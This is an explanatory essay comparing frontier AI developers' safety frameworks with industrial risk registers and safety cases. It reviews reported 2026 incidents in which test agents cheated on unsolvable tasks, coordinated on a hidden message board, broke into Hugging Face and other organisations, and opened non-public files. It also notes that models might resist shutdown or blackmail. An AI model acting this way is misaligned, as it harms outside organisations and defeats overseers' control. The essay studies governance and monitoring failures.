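One reason is that managers change jobs. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, a manager who stays in a job for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before one happens. Until then, the savings from skipped precautions appear in every appraisal. Paying senior managers in shares only partly corrects this. Suppose an executive owns $20 million of shares in the $50 billion company. Spending $25 million on safety reduces the holding's value by about $10,000. Halving the year's chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless is also worth $10,000 to the executive. The executive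 has as much reason to be careful as any other shareholder, but no reason to consider the other $450 billion.

Another reason is that people don't worry about costs they haven't thought of. If the Macondo register had listed a cost of $40 billion instead of $3 million, somebody might have questioned the decision to save rig time, even under the same bonus scheme. A better form would therefore have been useful to BP, but only if a manager or director with the power to delay the well had read it and asked about the entry.

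Companies could also give managers more reason to fear a disaster by withholding part of each bonus for ten years and cancelling it if one occurs. But if the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, a manager would expect to lose only about 1% of the withheld money. Cutting this year's bonus if the blowout preventer's tests are overdue would be a much stronger threat, because the manager could expect to be caught.

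## How AI developers' safety frameworks compare

Twelve companies that build the most advanced AI models have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks start with catastrophic risks and leave out late deliveries and cost overruns. A team using one would be unlikely to repeat the omission at Macondo, where engineers recorded a loss of well control as a modest cost. But managers could still fail to act on a risk they had identified, as at Texas City, where they had the danger in writing and spent the money on something else.

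Three frameworks matter most because their owners build many of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework by August 2026. The company was still using it to assess a new model in its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September.

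### Following one risk: help with a biological weapon

All three companies worry that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework has the most detailed procedure, so the steps below mostly follow it.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how. A typical one involves a person with some scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical skill. OpenAI divides the process into five stages, from idea to release, and asks where a model's advice would make a difference. This resembles the left side of the bow-tie diagram for a gas leak, except that the cause is a person acting deliberately.

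A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of a dangerous agent on its own. The other two companies set different thresholds.

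| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
| Higher threshold | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the work unaided | Help for the same people that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
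| Who approves release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The "appropriate governance function" |

Google's higher threshold is closer to the other developers' lower thresholds, and Google sets no separate level for models that help well-funded experts. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and correctly report different results.

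Measuring how much a model "helps" also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best models of 2023. The baseline should stay fixed because, if each new model were compared only with the last one, a company could release twenty models whose combined increase in help far exceeded the threshold, even though no single increase did.

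OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. Where it needs better evidence, it can commission laboratory studies or bring in experts to attack the model. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it. Google adds an "alert threshold" below its higher level, to warn staff before a model reaches that level.

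Suppose 100 biology graduates attempt a harmless laboratory task with tools available in 2021, and another 100 attempt it with the model's help. Five succeed in the first group and 20 in the second. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but someone must still judge whether that counts as "meaningful" help. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes that judgement after reading a report on the tests.

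If a model has crossed the "High" threshold, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before release. For each way the harm could happen, staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a level it must reach. They might train the model to refuse, monitor accounts for suspicious requests, and restrict some abilities to trusted users. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the other safeguards. Anthropic's list for its lower threshold is similar and includes classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and rewards for outsiders who find a way past them.

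These safeguards are barriers, and like the valves and sprays on the invented platform, they may not fail independently. A disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too. The problem is worse than with a gas leak because a person who wants a weapon can search for weaknesses, trying a thousand phrasings and then sharing the one that worked.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's staff describe the safeguards and the remaining risk in a second report. The advisory group then recommends release or asks for further work, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

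### Frameworks, registers and safety cases

The table sets this process beside a row in a project register and a British offshore safety case.

| | Register row | Safety case | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company lists | An event that could affect the project's objectives | The major accident hazards of one installation, and the barriers against them | A few dangerous capabilities of its most advanced models |
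| Who is protected | Whoever the objectives cover, often mainly the company | Workers on the installation | The public, potentially worldwide |
| Is a probability given? | Usually a band from 1 to 5 | Usually a calculated frequency | Usually not |
| Who owns the risk | A named person, who may lack authority | The company in charge of the installation | Senior executives |
| What forces action | The owner, or a manager who reads the score | Operating without an accepted case is illegal | The company's finding that a model has crossed a threshold |
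| Who checks | Managers and sometimes auditors | The regulator, before operation | Mainly the company, with some outside review |

The framework is closer to a safety case than to a register in its first two rows, because its list begins with the hazard and includes people with no connection to the company. Google also requires what it calls a safety case once a model reaches its higher threshold.

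The last two rows show where the three frameworks differ from HSE's regime. HSE could stop a platform from operating by refusing the company's safety case. No outsider has that power under any of the three frameworks. At Anthropic, a "Risk Report" is approved every three to six months by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models powerful enough to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreement, but the executives may already have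 acted by then.

Anthropic sets sensible conditions for choosing reviewers: they must have no financial interest in the company and must understand how a test of a model can mislead. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but that check does not cover whether its decisions were good. A reviewer with the same limits could have confirmed that National Grid performed its quarterly checks at North Hyde on time.

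OpenAI's framework promised third-party testing only where the company judged that a release warranted it, but OpenAI has since moved further towards outside scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. QinetiQ had a comparable role on the Nimrod and signed off without reading the reports, so the value of these assessments depends a good deal on how much the assessors read and what they can do if they object.

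Anthropic would prefer third parties, rather than developers themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. HSE plays roughly this role offshore.

### Thresholds instead of probabilities

A risk tolerance ideally combines a severity with a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state how likely such harm may be before the company must hold a model back. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google similarly refers to "an acceptable level" of risk.

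Google comes closest to giving a reason, noting that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so assessments often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic similarly thinks it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which precautions will be enough. Feynman could estimate the risk of a shuttle flight from the record of 2,900 earlier rockets, but nobody has a similar record for terrorists using AI models. A company can at least test whether a model helps a biology graduate in a laboratory.

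Invented figures show how strong this argument is. Suppose ten people worldwide seriously attempt a biological attack each year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people.

| Model available to all ten | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100 |
| Weak model, no safeguards | 0.2% | 200 |
| Strong model, no safeguards | 1% | 1,000 |
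| Strong model, safeguards stop 9 people in 10 from getting help | 0.19% | 190 |
| Strong model, safeguards stop 99 in 100 | 0.109% | 109 |

With the weaker set of safeguards, the strong model adds 90 expected deaths a year, but this figure relies on a guess about how many people attempt an attack. The model adds nine expected deaths if one person tries and 900 if a hundred do. A company that published 90 as its estimate would be claiming knowledge it did not have, and critics could reasonably ignore it.

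Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, which makes the choice hard for an outsider to question. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is a study by SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. A written tolerance also lets everybody see when a company relaxes it.

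The table adds another reason, because some of its comparisons hold even though its totals do not. Whatever the number of attackers, the better safeguards cut the added deaths by nine tenths, so a company could use the calculation to decide whether they are worth buying. In this example, the weak model released without any safeguards adds more expected deaths (100) than the strong model behind the weaker safeguards (90). Yet under a threshold that only the strong model crosses, the weak one needs no special precautions. Google explicitly deems the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of the company's levels. A threshold is in effect a risk matrix with two or three bands, and it can put risks in the wrong order for the same reason.

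Stelling and colleagues would keep thresholds but want a company to set a risk tolerance first. The company would then choose pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the model's ability and one for the safeguards, and explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance. The estimates behind that explanation would be rough, but writing them down would expose any disagreement as wide as the one at NASA.

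In its latest policy, Anthropic commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining why the benefits justify it. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) says the new reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the policy itself does not require a number.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this commitment. The second version, from 2024, kept its substance. Like the rule for an offshore platform, the commitment required the company to stop if the precautions were not in place.

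On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional promise. The company now lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For a model that could help a well-funded team invent a new biological weapon, for example, it recommends that the industry have security that can defeat well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers.

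Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it can automate AI research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or by roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. A model that crossed only the biological thresholds would not trigger either commitment.

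The company made explicit in April that it remains free to pause, and it promises to "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. Being free to pause does not ensure that it will, just as BP's freedom to stop drilling at Macondo did not prevent the blowout there.

Anthropic justifies the policy change by citing a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research, and the world may be no safer. The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. The reasoning is still plausible, particularly for biological weapons, because a terrorist who cannot use one model can use another.

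If developers measure their models' risk against their competitors', each can claim to add no risk even when their models together make an attack possible. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and a terrorist needs only one of them. Withdrawing any single model would leave the terrorist three others, so each company's claim would be true. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk this way could lead developers to weaken their standards collectively over time.

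All three frameworks compare the company with other developers in some form. OpenAI's has the clearest limits. The company may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it confirms that this has happened, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. The final condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but that limit still depends on the least careful company. Google lists what other public models can do among the factors in its decision, with no equivalent duty to announce it. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve a Risk Report in which the comparison plays a major part. British inspectors also compare a company with its industry, but they use recognised good practice as the standard rather than the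 least safe North Sea platform.

Other developers besides Anthropic also had conditions for stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eight companies whose policies include conditions for halting development, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The count does not measure how binding these conditions are. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and often leave it unclear who has the final say.

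An agreement between developers would address the collective action problem more directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt shared capability thresholds and prove that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies would not lose business to reckless ones. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reported the proposal in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The proposal is not binding until other companies or governments adopt it.

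### SaferAI's grades

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of the twelve frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

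A hypothetical company that matched the highest-scoring developer on each criterion would score 54% overall. The paper calls this the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting a tolerance and measuring against it | 17% | 39% |

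The difference between the top and bottom rows is the most useful result. Even the best existing practice on analysis scores only 39%, which supports the developers' claim that the science is immature. But a company doesn't need new science to improve its governance by appointing a risk officer or letting its internal auditors examine safety decisions, and some developer already does most of what the governance criteria ask. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for its equivalent of a risk officer. Airlines and banks use risk officers partly to resist commercial pressure, and AI developers face a lot of that pressure.

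Most developers scored near zero on finding risks that nobody has yet thought of. Stelling and colleagues observe that the frameworks focus on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and lack a process for detecting new threats. A developer that lists only four or five kinds of catastrophe may miss others, much as the Macondo team missed the explosion.

Under OpenAI's framework, a serious risk can stay off the main list. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and compulsory safeguards, only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody can yet measure doesn't qualify, however severe it might be. OpenAI keeps a second list for some of the risks that don't qualify, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and promises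 to research them. It dropped persuasion from the framework altogether in 2025 and handles it through other policies. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. This difference suggests that at least one of the two lists is wrong, or that the companies define severe harm differently.

The grades have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They gave credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, and the scoring involved judgement. The criteria were SaferAI's own and came from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the graders. Different criteria would have produced different percentages, though a company would probably lose marks under any reasonable criteria for having nobody in charge of risk.

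The percentages apply only to the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and several have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy, adding regular Risk Reports and outside reviewers and removing the promise to pause, so its score, then 34%, could now be higher or lower. Google added the lower set of thresholds. OpenAI published a second document for regulators in May 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. Anthropic's latest policy does include a detailed record of changes. It shows, for instance, that in July 2026 the company stopped sharing completely unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular staff because some of the information had become too sensitive. The company now guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees.

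### What the law adds

The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI they have since served as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management, so officials can compare the framework with those criteria.

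California's law relies mainly on publicity, requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only inside the company. Covering internal use matters because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. Google, for example, requires its safeguards against misuse by outsiders only for external releases, and relies on background checks and access controls for its own staff.

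California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety framework. In his newsletter, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Damage to the company's reputation would probably hurt it more than the fine.

This design also leaves unclear what counts as a violation, and vaguer frameworks are harder to violate. The state could enforce a commitment such as "we will stop training if the safeguard fails more than one test in a hundred", but a company that wrote "we may consider stopping, as appropriate" would risk nothing. A law that punishes companies for breaking their commitments therefore needs a minimum standard for what those commitments contain. The European code has one, unlike laws that only require companies to publish a framework.

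The companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that the document matches the company's practices to the Californian law and the European code, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document's topics include harmful manipulation, loss of control, reporting safety incidents to outsiders, and responsibility for managing risk. Manipulation is close to the subject that OpenAI had removed from its main framework a year earlier, so the legal requirements may already have lengthened one company's list. Anthropic also handles California's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate document, because its own policy uses the term in a plain sense that differs from the law's.

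A drawback of listing risks in separate documents is that the engineers who decide whether a model is ready may work from one list and the lawyers from another, as BP's drillers and its Major Accident Risk staff did.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic covered both commercial and catastrophic risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. A prospectus is the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risk. Anthropic lists hackers, lawsuits and dishonest employees, and also says the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.

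Companies publish such a list to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, and to make it harder for shareholders who lose money to claim that nobody warned them. Both purposes favour a long list. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

A prospectus reveals very little about how well a developer controls its risks. A developer with excellent safeguards and one with none could print the same paragraph about blackmail. Unlike a useful risk register, the prospectus doesn't give a risk's likelihood, an owner, a deadline or a test that a safeguard has to pass. But like a register entry that was ignored, it would make it hard for executives to claim ignorance after a disaster.

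The filing's order and emphasis may also be informative. In a long commentary on it, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. This is one critic's reading of a document written for investors, and Anthropic discusses the same dangers at much greater length elsewhere. But his reading fits the pattern at BP, where the audience for a list affected its contents.

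The filing is more revealing about the pressures on the company. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If Anthropic paused the training of a new model for six months, it would still owe $22 billion to $32 billion, though it could use much of the computing to serve existing customers or study safety. But the executives who approve the Risk Reports also have to pay these bills, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones.

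Anthropic also warns that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. After such an accident, the company could be judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, unable to pay for all the harm it caused.

### What developers keep to themselves

None of the three companies is known to have published its internal risk register, and the frameworks do not show whether the dangers they describe also appear in the lists that managers use to set budgets and deadlines.

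A few details of developers' internal risk management are public. In October 2024 Anthropic planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, following an international standard for information security. Google lists "internal risk taxonomies" among the sources it uses to identify new dangers. In its one paragraph on governance, it says that responsibilities are clearly defined but does not name anyone who holds them. Companies of this size probably keep risk registers, but they may record a delayed data centre and a stolen model on separate lists, with different owners who seldom meet.

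Even under an excellent framework, a manager who saw a late monitoring system only as a delay might postpone a safeguard that the argument for releasing a model depends on, as the manager of the hypothetical platform did with the valves.

Someone with access could check for this fairly easily. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could take each safeguard that the company relies on in its latest report, look for it in the register of the team that maintains it, and see whether the entry mentions its purpose. They could also ask who has the authority to postpone the safeguard and whether that person has read the framework.

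## Did the AI frameworks cover the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is a model that can act on a computer, for instance by running programs or opening web pages. OpenAI had set these agents a test of hacking skill, and they were looking for ways to cheat when they attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

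At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations during similar tests. In a third case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia. The known damage fell far short of either company's definition of a catastrophe. The incidents are still useful for judging the frameworks because barriers failed and people had to decide how to respond.

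### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

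OpenAI had identified the hazard. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for cybersecurity, and the governance framework it published in May covers loss of control. The agents were taking a test that OpenAI runs to measure this danger. By contrast, the Macondo team never recorded a blowout as a threat to life.

The framework's coverage of testing was weaker. Under the rules quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), models at the High level must have adequate safeguards "before they are deployed", and only models at the Critical level also need them during development. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had also left out the protections that customers' models have, to measure what the tested models could do without them. The governance framework goes only a little further, applying OpenAI's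 risk process to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get around human oversight.

OpenAI's account of the incident does not mention the prototype crossing a threshold. The company announced in August that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level, but it says Astra was not involved. A model could break into a company and still cause far less severe harm than the thresholds are meant to prevent.

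Staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this service as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

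A week later the agents' activity took the service offline. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed and failed to act on. The case resembles North Hyde, where nobody acted on the moisture reading. OpenAI says some of the signals look clearer in hindsight, which is a fair defence of its response to the first notes in May. It is a weaker defence of the decision on 27 June, because by then the responders knew that agents were using the service to communicate and move around the network.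 OpenAI had a second chance after the outage, but although it closed the gap the agents had used, it restarted the tests before its leaders knew that agents were working together.

OpenAI's framework did not prompt its eventual response. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

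One cause of the attack was that the test included tasks the agents could not solve. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. A manager might reasonably have recorded "some test questions don't work" in a project register as a minor quality problem, like the late valves on the invented platform. But agents that could not solve a task honestly were much more likely to start looking for a way out.

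METR's investigation is valuable on what the agents did, but it did not examine why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, or cover the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR says its report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions.

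One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral investigator with the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which is fairly believable because it is so unflattering to the company. But an outsider might have asked who knew about the alert of 27 June and what OpenAI would have lost by stopping the test.

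### Anthropic's models and the three organisations

Anthropic's case began when a contractor mistakenly left internet access open in an environment used for hacking tests, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, again so that testers could measure their full ability. They were told that they had no internet access and that the targets were simulated, but in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and Anthropic thinks they may have explained away the evidence that the systems were real.

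Anthropic had named this hazard too, at least in general terms. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes the aim that its models "do not autonomously cause harm". Anthropic had also spent much of the spring on related problems. In April it began a company-wide security programme and moved about 150 product engineers from their normal work to support it. It also froze changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Over about a month, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of these environments and kept those environments out of training until the problems were fixed.

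Anthropic says this work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all." The company monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. BP had left a similar gap when it exempted hired rigs from its Major Accident Risk process.

No threshold appears to have played a part here either. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend on whether it can automate AI research, so breaking into a stranger's computer does not trigger them. The company started looking for such incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own, not because of anything in Anthropic's policy. The earliest breach was in April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), so Anthropic's checks had missed it for about three months.

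A further incident shows that the open connection was only part of the problem. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it access. A correctly configured environment would have prevented the three breaches that Anthropic reported, but it would not have made the models more careful about what they did once online.

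### The Medicare files

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its non-public files could contain anything from draft guidance to patients' records. Which kind was opened would matter a great deal to the people concerned, but opening a few files of either kind falls far short of what OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm.

The framework's cyber thresholds concern the ability to attack computer systems, so they cover the general hazard. But a model doesn't need great hacking skill to open files it should not see if, for instance, the owner has protected them badly. Such an incident shows that the agent went beyond what its users or developers had authorised, but it doesn't show that the model has crossed a threshold.

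The framework's safeguard requirements would depend on the model's level and on how OpenAI was using it. A High-level agent in a released product should have had safeguards, and investigators could ask why they failed. A High-level agent in training could open the files without OpenAI breaking the rule on release. In either case, OpenAI would need its own monitoring or a complaint from the files' owner to learn what had happened, because the thresholds measure what a model can do in tests, not what it does elsewhere.

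### What the rules required and what managers chose

Both companies slowed down after the July incidents, and only some of the delays followed from a written threshold.

| What the company did in 2026 | Whether a written threshold required it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and, by 25 July, all training of the prototype | No threshold cited |
| OpenAI slowed work on Astra from 7 August | Yes, according to OpenAI |
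| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Partly, to the extent that the pause covered Astra |
| OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No threshold cited |
| Anthropic paused outside cyber tests, and some training for several weeks | No threshold cited |
| OpenAI paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models in September | No threshold cited |
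| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | No threshold cited; OpenAI refers to its "safety standards" |

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI took this precaution before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

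The framework's contribution to the wider pause is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gives both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If OpenAI had not just accidentally attacked another company, the threshold might still have forced much the same delay, or OpenAI might have interpreted its rules less strictly.

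Fortune calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. In a separate post, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks, after incidents that led it to redesign its safeguards. Managers can stop work without a threshold when they are worried enough, but they can also decide to continue, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

In September OpenAI stopped work again. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead connects the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Neither explanation involves a model crossing a new capability threshold.

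The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned behaviour. OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (September 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Two models with equal hacking skill would get the same rating on a capability threshold, even if one stayed within its instructions and the other often ignored them. OpenAI's managers held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of its behaviour, but a less careful company with the same thresholds might have released it.

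### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules

OpenAI's most useful change may be that responders now need a reason to let an activity continue after a serious alarm, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the test. The company's monitoring system now alerts the safety, security and research teams when it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

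OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check, because the company improved its detection methods with the incident in mind. A security tool did raise an alarm two weeks before the breach, but people decided to carry on, so better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which gives managers a reason to cut it back when they are under pressure to save money.

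By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These rules cover the earlier stages that the High threshold left out. OpenAI still decides whether a model passes, and in its post it says only that such decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

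In August the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework and to adopt an approach that "extends beyond" it. The November post describes new processes rather than a new edition of the framework. The difference matters because California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, and because a company can change an internal process more easily than a published framework.

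Anthropic's main changes are also outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It built a program that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to checking that the environment is sealed before every test, confirming that each task is solvable, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring its actions as they happen. BP and Transocean had agreed on similar practices, but they came too late for the Deepwater Horizon. Anthropic resumed cyber tests by outside organisations only once its new practices were in place.

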